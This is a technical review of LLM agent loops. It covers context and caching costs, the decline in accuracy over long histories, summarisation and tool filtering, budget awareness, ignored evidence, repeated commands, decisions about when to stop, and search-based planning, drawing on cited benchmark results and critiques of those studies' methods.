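The runtime resends the whole history on every turn. Suppose the first prompt has p tokens and each turn adds g more. On turn t the model reads p + (t − 1)g tokens, and over T turns it reads

total input = T × p + g × T(T − 1)/2

With a 5,000-token prompt and 2,000 new tokens per turn, 100 turns come to

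100 × 5,000 + 2,000 × 4,950 = 10,400,000 tokens

The final history has only 205,000 tokens, so the model has processed each of them about 50 times on average. The total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, and a 200-turn run would process 40.8 million. Early observations add the most tokens because the model processes them again on every later turn. A 10,000-token file opened in turn 5 adds 950,000 tokens to the 100-turn total, compared with 50,000 if it is opened in turn 95.

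Now suppose the runtime replaces the old turns with a 3,000-token summary every 25 turns. The first 25 turns process 25 × 5,000 + 2,000 × 300 = 725,000 tokens. Each later block starts from 8,000 tokens (the prompt plus the summary) and processes 800,000. The total is

725,000 + 3 × 800,000 = 3,125,000 tokens

Writing the three summaries adds about 171,000 tokens, because the model reads the history once for each. With resets, the total grows in proportion to the number of turns, so 200 turns would take about 6.3 million tokens instead of 40.8 million.

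### What caching saves

Providers make rereading cheaper with prompt caching, which stores the intermediate values the model computes for each token and reuses them as long as the start of the prompt stays exactly the same. *Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly a tenth of the standard price.

In the 100-turn example without resets, only 203,000 of the 10.4 million tokens are new when the model reads them. If the rest cost a tenth as much, the run costs about the same as 1.2 million full-price tokens. With both caching and resets, it costs about the same as 0.5 million. Resets therefore still save money, but much less than before. (These figures leave out the model's own output and any charge for storing text in the cache.)

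Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, found that caching lowered costs by 41% to 80% in over 500 web-research sessions with four models. Caching only the fixed instructions saved about as much as caching everything, and GPT-4o also responded faster, so they recommend leaving tool results out of the cache. But their instructions were 10,000 tokens long and accounted for most of the possible savings. In the 100-turn example, caching only the 5,000-token prompt would save about 4%, while caching everything would save 88%.

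The cache works only up to the first difference between two prompts. A timestamp at the top of the instructions makes the server recompute everything after it, and a change in the list of tools can do the same. Cached text also expires after five minutes to 24 hours, depending on the provider, so a long wait for a person's approval may mean paying full price again.

Shortening a history also breaks the cache, because the model has to recompute everything after the edit, even text that hasn't changed. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested a server that reuses the cached values for the unchanged text. This is an approximation, since the model computed those values when different text came before them. It cut the computation spent on reading prompts by 4% to 15% with no measurable loss of accuracy, though the paper tested it on only one model.

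Caching doesn't free space in the context window. The model still works from the same long history, and long histories seem to cause problems of their own.

### Accuracy as the history grows

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents 15 kinds of office task, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same but varied how much text the agent had to read. Each model made 75 attempts at each length, using a ReAct loop.

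| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

These models are about a year old, so current ones may do much better. Length is only part of the reason for the fall. A website with more courses also has more exams to copy, which gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. Claude's window held only 200,000 tokens, so the runtime had to drop some text when Claude's history grew longer than that.

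Still, the agents changed how they worked. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most of them stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. One agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop with more than 200, found no match and concluded that none existed.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four large open models as web-search agents and found that accuracy dropped sharply in longer runs. Long before the context window was full, the models often gave up or gave a wrong answer despite expressing uncertainty about it in their reasoning. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways.

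Hard questions also lead to long runs, which could explain much of this. To check, the researchers had another model mark whether each step made progress. Among GLM-4.7 runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps were generally more likely to end this way. Longer runs were also generally more likely to do so than shorter runs with a similar share of fruitless steps. The contents of a history therefore seem to matter as well as its length. *AgentLongBench* (2026) supports this, since the models it tested did worse when the answer was inside dense tool logs, even at the same total length.

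Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline. Nine models, most of them older or small, did simple tasks such as tracking account balances through up to 32 operations. Success fell faster when the models saw only a shortened history, and at about the usual rate when all the operations came in a single message. Neither result rules out an effect of length, because shortening the history may have removed information the models needed, and putting every operation in one message left about as much text to read. The experiment is better evidence that carelessly shortening a history reduces success.

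### What shortening can lose

Developers have several ways to keep a history short, and each can lose something different:

| Method | What stays in the prompt | What can go missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut long tool output | Usually the first part of each output | A line further down that the agent needed |
| Drop old turns or old tool output | The latest turns, word for word | Early instructions and the record of what has failed |
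| Summarise | A short account of the run | Exact values, reasons for ruling something out, untried leads |
| Write notes to files | Whatever the agent reads back in | Anything it didn't write down or doesn't reread |

If a test program prints the important error at the end of a long output, keeping only the beginning would hide it. Summaries lose more detail than their length suggests. In the 100-turn example, each 3,000-token summary replaces at least 50,000 tokens. Notes in files survive a reset but can become outdated, as in the file-lock task.

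Xia and colleagues compared several of these methods. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, with at most 100 turns per run, the results included:

| Method | Accuracy | Tool calls per run | Gave up or answered wrongly while uncertain | Gave no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 33.8% | 27.7 | 58.2% | 0% |
| Keep tool output from the latest three turns | 42.0% | 50.3 | 39.0% | 5.8% |
| Delete all tool output but the last at 32,000 tokens | 46.0% | 46.3 | 33.6% | 10.2% |
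| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 49.0% | 62.8 | 1.4% | 41.6% |

All three methods raised accuracy, but the agents also made far more tool calls, so much of the gain seems to come from searching for longer. With summaries, the agent almost never gave up, but it often produced no answer. When the agent gave up or was uncertain, asking it up to twice to continue lowered the rate of these endings only from 58.2% to 57.8%, with the record of failed searches still in its history.

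It may be better to keep bulky text out of the history than to summarise it later. In LOCA-bench, Zeng and colleagues let models write short programs that called several tools and returned only the final result. With 128,000 tokens to read, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 38.7% to 49.3% with these programs, whereas summarising its history lowered the rate slightly, to 36.0%. Either change could be due to chance, since each rate comes from only 75 attempts, but the programs helped all four models tested. An agent can also write a program to go through every page of a product list, which makes it less likely to stop after the first.

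### Planned branches that agents forget

*RE-TRAC* used GPT-5 to check web-research runs that ended in a wrong answer for forgotten branches. GPT-5 judged that 93.0% of the failed runs by GLM-4.7 contained one, as did 92.7% of those by DeepSeek-V3.2 and 83.4% of those by Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model trained for web research. These shares don't show that forgetting caused the failures, because there are no matching figures for successful runs. Successful runs may also contain forgotten branches, since an agent that finds the answer early has good reason to leave its other ideas untried.

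The proposed remedy runs the agent several times in a row. After each run, the model writes a summary under fixed headings: its best answer and conclusions, the evidence and where it came from, and the open questions, failed attempts and untried branches. The next run starts with only the question and this summary. On 300 BrowseComp questions, the accuracy was:

| Model | One run | Eight linked runs | Eight separate runs with a weighted vote |
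| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 25.7% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| o3 | 54.9% | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 66.6% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 60.8% | 57.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.7% | 60.7% | 48.0% |

Linked runs beat a single run by 15 to 23 points, but most of this gain comes from trying eight times. For four of the five models, eight separate runs did almost as well when each answer was weighted by the model's confidence in it. Linked runs have a clearer advantage in efficiency, since with o3 they used about half as many tokens and tool calls as separate runs because later runs didn't need to repeat earlier searches.

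A summary can also keep an agent following its earlier line of search. When prompted to judge for itself whether the summary was useful and to search as widely as possible, o3 reached a final accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 68.9% without that advice. The quality of the summary matters too. A 4-billion-parameter agent improved from 30.0% to 38.5% when GLM-4.7 wrote its summaries, although a 30-billion-parameter agent didn't improve. With this setup, GLM-4.7 chose which leads the agent would see on its next attempt.

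### Showing the model fewer tools

Tool descriptions take up context space on every turn, and some agents have more than a hundred tools. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that picks a few tools to show the model at each step. The filter stores the order of tool calls from past successful runs and finds the point in those records that matches the agent's calls since the user's last message. It then ranks the tools that came next, based on how often each one followed and how closely the current conversation resembles the earlier ones.

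In a test with 128 tools for shops and telephone companies, the filter showed GPT-5.4 only five at each step. Input fell 80%, from 14,200 to 2,800 tokens per step, and the model chose the right tool 61.9% of the time, up from 57.2%. But the researchers put the correct call into the history after every choice, so an early mistake couldn't affect later steps. When GPT-5.4 had to continue from its own choices, it needed to see about 23% of the tools to match its results with the full list, completing 58.3% of requests with the filter and 58.2% with all the tools. This still cut input by 61%.

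The saving in money may be smaller than the saving in tokens. If the tool descriptions come before the history, changing them at every step prevents the cached history from being reused. If cached tokens were a tenth of the price of new ones, 14,200 cached tokens would cost less than 2,800 new ones.

The filter also takes over part of the decision. In one case, a customer asked for a prepaid return label. With all the tools available, the model tried to start a return. When the filter ranked that tool ninth and didn't show it, the model chose the correct one. The model wrote the command both times, but the second time the filter had already ruled out that mistake. The filter can also leave out the correct tool, so that the model can't choose it. This is more likely in situations that past runs don't cover, and a new system has no past runs.

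### Telling the agent what remains

A larger allowance doesn't help an agent that stops before using it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited how often search agents could call each of two tools, one to search the web and one to open a page. They measured the total cost of a question as

cost = token cost + Σᵢ (calls to tool i × price per call)

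where the token cost takes the lower price of cached input into account. They then added a short message after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, the results were:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| ReAct | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
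| ReAct | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| ReAct told its budget | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

With a limit of 100, the ordinary agent made only about 14 searches on average, so raising the limit further would make little difference. The agent that was told its budget did as well with a limit of 10 as the ordinary agent did with 100, at 31% lower cost. With a limit of 100, it reached 14.6%. The budget message raised accuracy for all three models on all three search tests, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Some of this gain could come from the prompt's advice rather than the budget information, because the prompt also recommended how to use the tools at different budget levels and told the agent to make the best use of its resources.

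Small models may need training to use information about their budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters their total and remaining budget on every turn, but the untrained models still struggled to finish within it. Reinforcement learning that penalised exceeding the budget helped considerably, and the agents also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training. A fixed penalty for any excess was generally best at keeping agents within the budget, while a penalty that grew gradually with the excess most often gave the highest success rate within the budget.

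### When the context window is nearly full

Information about limits can also make an agent stop too soon. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI company Cognition had seen Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it treated its context as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Researchers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

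*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks that can take thousands of moves. Some failures came from a model abandoning the puzzle with a statement that it was too long for the model's limits. These made up 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked afterwards how many tokens they had needed, models overestimated by about 24% in attempts with such statements and underestimated by 19% in the others. Igbinedion and colleagues think the overestimates lead models to give up. But the models made these estimates after their attempts, so a model could also overestimate because its own output had just described the task as too long.

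Agents with tools more often underestimate than overestimate how much budget they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed runs and asked five models at each turn how much more budget they would need. Underestimates were more common in all 20 combinations of model and task environment. Ending a run once the model judged success impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

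Zeng and colleagues also found that showing the remaining context after each tool call raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 21.3% to 33.3% but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's from 10.7% to 4.0%.

In most agents, the runtime decides when to shorten the history. Devoto and colleagues let the model decide, using a command that replaces any part of the history with a summary and stores the original for later. They compared this with a runtime that summarised automatically at 80% of the context limit. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy was 21% with automatic summaries and 56% with the command. The gains shrank as the limit increased, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with the command than with automatic summaries until the limit was large. Opus used the command in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other three models. When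 warned that its context was nearly full, it usually gave an answer instead of making room.

The models in these runs chose when to shorten their own histories, but the developers told them in one sentence of the prompt to consider it only once the history reached 85% of the limit. Without that instruction, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first used the command at 29% of the limit instead of 84%, and Opus at 16%. GPT-6.1 Sol's timing changed less. Without it, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored about 8 points below the automatic version at limits of 128,000 tokens or more.

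## Ignored evidence, repetition and the decision to stop

An agent can have an observation in its context window and still make no use of it. Let o be the result a tool returned and o′ another result it could have returned. The observation affects the next command a only if

P(a | h, o) ≠ P(a | h, o′)

for some such o′. If the probabilities are the same whatever the tool returns, and remain the same on later turns, the agent might as well not have called the tool.

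An observation can matter without changing the agent's plan. When the test passed in turn 4 of the date-parser run, the agent finished, but the result still mattered if a failure would have led to another edit. The best way to find out whether an agent ignored a result would be to change the result and rerun the agent from the same point. The largest study of ignored evidence instead looked for signs of it in traces.

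### Agents doing science

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Four domains mostly involved carrying out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. Three involved working out something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each ran in two forms of the loop, one with ReAct's text format and one with structured tool calls.

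The agents did well on procedural tasks when they had guidance. On the hardest versions of the ion and molecule identification tasks, even the best combination of model and loop scored below 60%.

To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of the ReAct traces, apparently 626 of them. It first marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment and commitment to an answer. In a second pass, it drew links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. The researchers then searched these graphs for fixed patterns:

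| Pattern | What counts | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence ignored | A tool result that informs nothing later | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no test | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Beliefs never updated | No revised hypothesis in the whole run | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after refutation | Evidence against a hypothesis leads to a new one | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |

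(One passage in the appendix gives very different figures, with evidence ignored in 88% of traces for both Claude and GPT-4o, and revision after refutation in 4% and 1%.)

In one run, Claude obtained a list of 20 possible structures that included the right one, then guessed at structures one by one without using the list. In another, it found that a simulated spectrum didn't match the measured one and wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

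### What the 68% measures

The percentages measure how many traces were flagged, not how much evidence was ignored. If one unused result is enough to flag a trace, a long run is likely to be flagged even when the agent ignores few results. Suppose a run has 30 tool results and the agent ignores each with a probability of 3.7%. The chance of at least one ignored result is then 1 − 0.963³⁰, or about 68%. Claude, the most successful of the three models, also tended to make the most tool calls, which may be why it had the highest rate.

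The labelling rules probably inflate the rate too. Every tool result counts as evidence, including a message that a file has been saved. The rules also don't allow evidence to be linked directly to the next test, so if an agent read an error message and immediately opened the right file without writing an interpretation, the message could count as ignored. These rules may explain why the rate was higher in procedural domains (82%) than in domains where the agent had to work out something hidden (60%).

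The other two headline figures need similar care, because an agent has no reason to revise a first hypothesis that is right, and it can't revise its beliefs in response to contrary evidence it never meets. Contradictions that the agent leaves unresolved are a more direct sign of trouble. They appeared in 23% of Claude's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's.

Three experts checked the labels in 25 traces. They agreed with Claude's labels 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6%. But they seem to have judged whether existing labels were correct, and nearly all were, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.067, although a version adjusted for such lopsided ratings gave 0.853. A bigger problem is that evidence counts as ignored when a link is missing, and someone checking the existing links may not notice a missing one.

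A count of ignored evidence would be more meaningful if it left out results the agent didn't need, since ignoring those is harmless. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to pick out the smallest set of results that supports the final answer, and treats the rest as unnecessary. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this method was about 94% accurate at spotting unnecessary steps that the researchers had planted.

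### How much the form of the loop mattered

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what accounted for differences in success. In the abstract, they attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold, their word for the form of the loop. In the body of the paper, they attribute the 41.4% more narrowly to reasoning ability, which they estimated from each model's answers to separate questions about each domain. In an appendix analysis that combines knowledge and reasoning, they attribute 45.2% to the model. With only three models, it is hard to separate reasoning ability from other differences between them, such as how much training they had with tools.

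The 1.5% comes from comparing two loops that gave the model the same tools and let it choose every command based on a growing history, so a large difference would have been surprising. The paper concludes that better scaffolds alone can't repair the failures, but it tested no search algorithm, separate planner or second model, so its results show little about what those could do.

Two of the three models were fairly old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from STOCKTAKE, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 named most of the hidden problems but often handled them expensively.

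### How errors accumulate

Even a small error rate becomes serious over a long run. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. But agents can also notice and repair errors. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors the agent repairs. The chance of finishing n steps with no unrepaired error is

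(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 0.01) and repairs 80% of those errors (r = 0.8), only one step in 500 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. The chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps without repairs and after about 346 with them. Repairing errors can therefore make an agent much more reliable over long runs, even if it makes just as many.

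*When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors without help. The rate was 76.0% when the second error was of the same type as the first and 47.5% when it was of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, but some types of error may also be easier to fix. Setting r to 0.568 in the formula gives a chance of success over 100 steps of about 0.65.

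Models may also correct errors without mentioning them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed a false claim either in a model's own reasoning or in text labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models explicitly rejected the claim much more often when it had one of these labels. But when the claim was in their own reasoning, they often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so changing the label led them to point out more errors but didn't improve their final answers.

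### Reading one's own mistakes

The formula assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that required no planning. The prompt contained a list of words, each with a number. On every turn the model received one word, added its number to a running total and replied with the new total.

Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, were still free of errors. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, about 86% of its runs would have been error-free at that point.

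The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also did worse when it contained errors.

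A likely reason is that models learn to continue text plausibly, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. This resembles self-delusion, the error in the two-box example.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing their old reasoning from the history helped. Showing non-reasoning models only the latest turns also helped, but this works only when the agent doesn't need the older ones. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well, since some made new errors while checking or ran out of context sooner.

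Later results suggest that reasoning is only a partial cure. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models hard problems together with one or two incorrect solutions and asked them to check those solutions first. Averaged over four sets of competition maths problems, the scores with one incorrect solution were:

| Model | No earlier solution | One incorrect solution |
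| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The strongest models lost only two or three points, which could partly be chance because each set had only 10 to 21 problems. The smaller models lost much more. Telling open models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their scores on most tests. On a number puzzle, their new attempts also resembled the incorrect solution more than attempts made without seeing it did.

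The two studies are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when a model can disregard its earlier answers. The reasoning models in the addition task didn't refer back to their earlier answers, but a full solution to a hard problem contains an approach that may still look promising after the model has rejected the answer. However, these solutions came from a few selected models, often not the one under test, and the task had no tools. An agent that gets new observations may recover more easily.

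In a study of actual tool use, Ríos-García and colleagues replayed all but the last one or two steps of failed runs, then let the agent continue. It succeeded at most 12% of the time in the tasks on molecules and ions, compared with at least 40% in the machine-learning tasks. Misleading reasoning in the history probably explains part of the difference. But the replay also repeated every tool call, and an agent identifying ions has a limited amount of solution, so it may have had too little left to recover.

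### Repeated commands

The clearest case of an unused observation is an agent that repeats a command and gets the same result. Yao and colleagues saw ReAct get stuck this way in 2022. This is usually a clearer mistake than path lock-in, though some repeats are sensible, such as checking whether a slow job has finished.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition in CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tool-use tasks. In one run, an agent counting clusters of servers searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same location each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

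With its full history, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of runs. When the runtime summarised the history beyond 4,096 tokens, the share rose to 57.3%. Runs with such a repeat failed more often for all six models in this comparison, which used summarised histories:

| Model | Failure rate with a repeat | Failure rate without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
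| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

Hard tasks could cause both repeats and failures, so the gap doesn't show how much harm the repeats do.

Repetition is common in other settings too. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that 21% of one web agent's actions were repeats. Skill at choosing a single command is weak evidence that an agent will avoid getting stuck. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested a model that chose the right tool for all 200 single requests, but in longer tasks it took the same action in the same state at least three times in 44 of 134 household runs, 64 of 100 map-reading runs and 51 of 100 cooking runs. Most of the runs with these repeats failed, though 14 of the 44 household runs succeeded.

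### Why a failed command comes back

A failed command often leaves the environment unchanged, so the next observation looks much like the last one and gives the model little new information that would lead it to choose a different command. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) suggests this explanation for agents that kept trying the same moves on a mechanical puzzle.

The text of the failed command may also invite the model to copy it. To measure this, Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compared the probability of a failing command before and after it appeared in the history with an error message. Let a be the command, e the error message and n a neutral reply that says only that the tool received the call. The change in log-probability has two parts:

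copying = log P(a | h, a, n) − log P(a | h)

meaning = log P(a | h, a, e) − log P(a | h, a, n)

If the model made good use of the error message, the second part would be negative and large enough to outweigh the first. But the failing command became more probable in all six models tested. Its average probability among four candidate commands rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and copying accounted for 83% of the increase.

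The models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones in the same family copied less. Gumaan also constructed the failing commands used in the test, and the models were unlikely to write them on their own. In a real run, the model has just chosen the command that failed, so the command's probability was often already high. The experiment shows that copying happens, but not that recording a failed command usually makes an agent more likely to repeat it.

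In Gumaan's test, deleting the record of the failure multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it returned the model to the situation that had led to the failed command. Chen, Singh and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-8B. When they removed the record of its latest completed call, the model issued the call again 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

The two studies had different results on whether rewording the record helps. Gumaan removed 76% of the increase by replacing the failed command with a short description of what went wrong. For the larger Qwen3-8B, a paraphrase worked no better than the original text. At points where the model had previously repeated itself, it did so again 15.3% of the time with the exact record, 17.6% with a one-line paraphrase and 43.3% with no record. For models of that size or larger, keeping some record therefore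 seems more important than rewording it.

### What reduces repetition

A record of past actions doesn't reliably prevent repetition. Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of runs even with its full history. Summaries that listed every past action hardly helped, and Gumaan found no benefit from an instruction not to repeat failed calls. A runtime can refuse exact repeats and return the earlier result, but Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks with such a blocker, about as often as without it.

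Training worked much better. Chen, Singh and colleagues paired each repeated command with the agent's first later command that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the latter. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a repeated command fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. On a web-research test, a version trained on more varied examples reduced the share from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy.

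Success on CodeGym rose by about seven points for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models but barely changed for Qwen3-8B (25.1% to 25.9%). Repeats therefore seem to be mostly a symptom of failure in the smallest model, which couldn't solve most of the tasks anyway, and more of a cause in the larger ones.

### Deciding when to stop

A sole decision-maker also decides when its work is finished. In the date-parser example, the agent could have stopped after turn 3 with the same repair but no evidence that it worked. Let q be the probability that the work is already right, and d the chance that a check leads the agent to find and fix a fault if there is one. Checking before stopping raises the probability of success from q to

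q + (1 − q) × d

If q is 0.9 and d is 0.8, one check raises q to 0.98. An overconfident agent will underestimate this benefit and may skip the check.

Two experts working with Ríos-García and colleagues labelled these decisions by hand in 773 traces. The published counts cover two of the models and both forms of the loop:

| Behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave a final answer too early | 45 | 133 |
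| Gave up | 33 | 54 |
| Reached the turn limit | 40 | 54 |
| Left out a needed check | 135 | 141 |
| Tried to check something | 791 | 642 |
| Submitted a correct answer | 265 | 63 |

The paper doesn't give the number of traces for each model, so its counts don't give exact rates. If the counts cover all 773 traces and an agent can answer too early only once per run, agents answered too early in about 23% of runs. Another 11% of runs ended with the agent giving up, and 12% ended at the turn limit. GPT-4o answered too early about three times as often as Claude.

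Both models tried to check their work far more often than they left out a needed check. But a check is useful only if it can reveal the fault. Manglik and colleagues give an example finding about difficult exam questions. In 94 of 112 wrong answers that used Python, the code ran without errors but solved the wrong mathematical problem. The agent cross-checked its result in 19 runs but never caught the mistake, because the checks relied on the same wrong assumptions. An agent can therefore report success after a check without having good evidence for it.

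Agents also continue when they are making no progress. In CodeGym, Qwen3-8B's runs with repeats took an average of 10.5 more actions than those without. Runtimes can limit this waste. The web agent that repeated 21% of its actions had a rule that ended the run after more than three identical actions on the same page or three invalid commands in a row. Such a rule saves resources but doesn't complete the task, and it can end a run over a formatting error. A related agent sometimes reasoned correctly that it should scroll but wrote the command in a form the runtime couldn't read.

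Asking an agent to continue did little to prevent early stopping in the web-search experiments with GLM-4.7, but training against repetition can change when an agent stops. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B at 250 points where it had previously repeated itself. After training, it ended the run at 24.0% of those points, up from 3.6%, but it chose the command that had originally broken the loop about as often as before. Its runs on CodeGym became about a third as long and its success rate did not fall, so many of the steps it no longer took were probably in runs that would have failed anyway.

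## What an external search or orchestrator adds

Developers can hand some of a model's decisions to a search algorithm, a fixed workflow or an orchestrator instead of training the model to make better choices.

| Design | Who picks the next command | State kept outside the history | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single loop | The model | None, apart from files the agent writes | Rereading a growing history |
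| External search | The model proposes several, and an algorithm picks by score | A tree of partial attempts and their scores, often with copies of the environment | Work on branches that the search abandons |
| Fixed workflow | A program sets the kind of step, and the model fills it in | The order of the steps and the result of each | Steps the task doesn't need, and problems the order doesn't allow for |
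| Orchestrator | Each worker model, within the subtask it receives | The subtasks and a separate history for each worker | Messages between models, and whatever those messages leave out |

The orchestrator is often a model in an ordinary loop. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes this arrangement in Claude Code and Codex, where the main agent has a tool that starts a sub-agent. The sub-agent has its own context window, instructions and restricted list of tools, and it returns its result to the main agent. The main agent still picks all its own commands, but the sub-agent works on a subtask it didn't choose.

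### A search over plans

*ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the A* search algorithm to sequences of tool calls. The algorithm keeps a list of partial plans and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total cost, f = g + h, where g is the cost of the plan so far and h is the estimated remaining cost.

These costs measure doubt, not money. The program samples several possible next calls from the model, and a call adds more to g if few of the samples agree on it. To estimate h, the model imagines a complete plan, and the program checks how far along the current one is. A simplified version is:

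g = Σ (1 − share of samples that chose each call)

h = 1 − (calls so far / calls in the imagined plan)

The full method also lowers the cost of plans that resemble ones that worked before. Suppose a user wants a train ticket, and the right plan is to set the destination, set the date, search for trains and select one. With invented numbers, the search might go like this:

| Round | Plan so far | Share of samples for the last call | Calls in imagined plan | g | h | f |
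| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search | 60% | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Destination | 40% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 2 | Search, select | 50% | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Search, destination | 50% | 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Destination, date | 90% | 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

In round 2, the algorithm extends the plan that starts with a search because its cost, 0.90, is the lowest. Both extensions cost more than 1.35, the cost of the plan that starts with the destination, so the algorithm goes back to that plan in round 3. A single loop would have started with the search 60% of the time and would have changed course only if the model wrote a command to do so.

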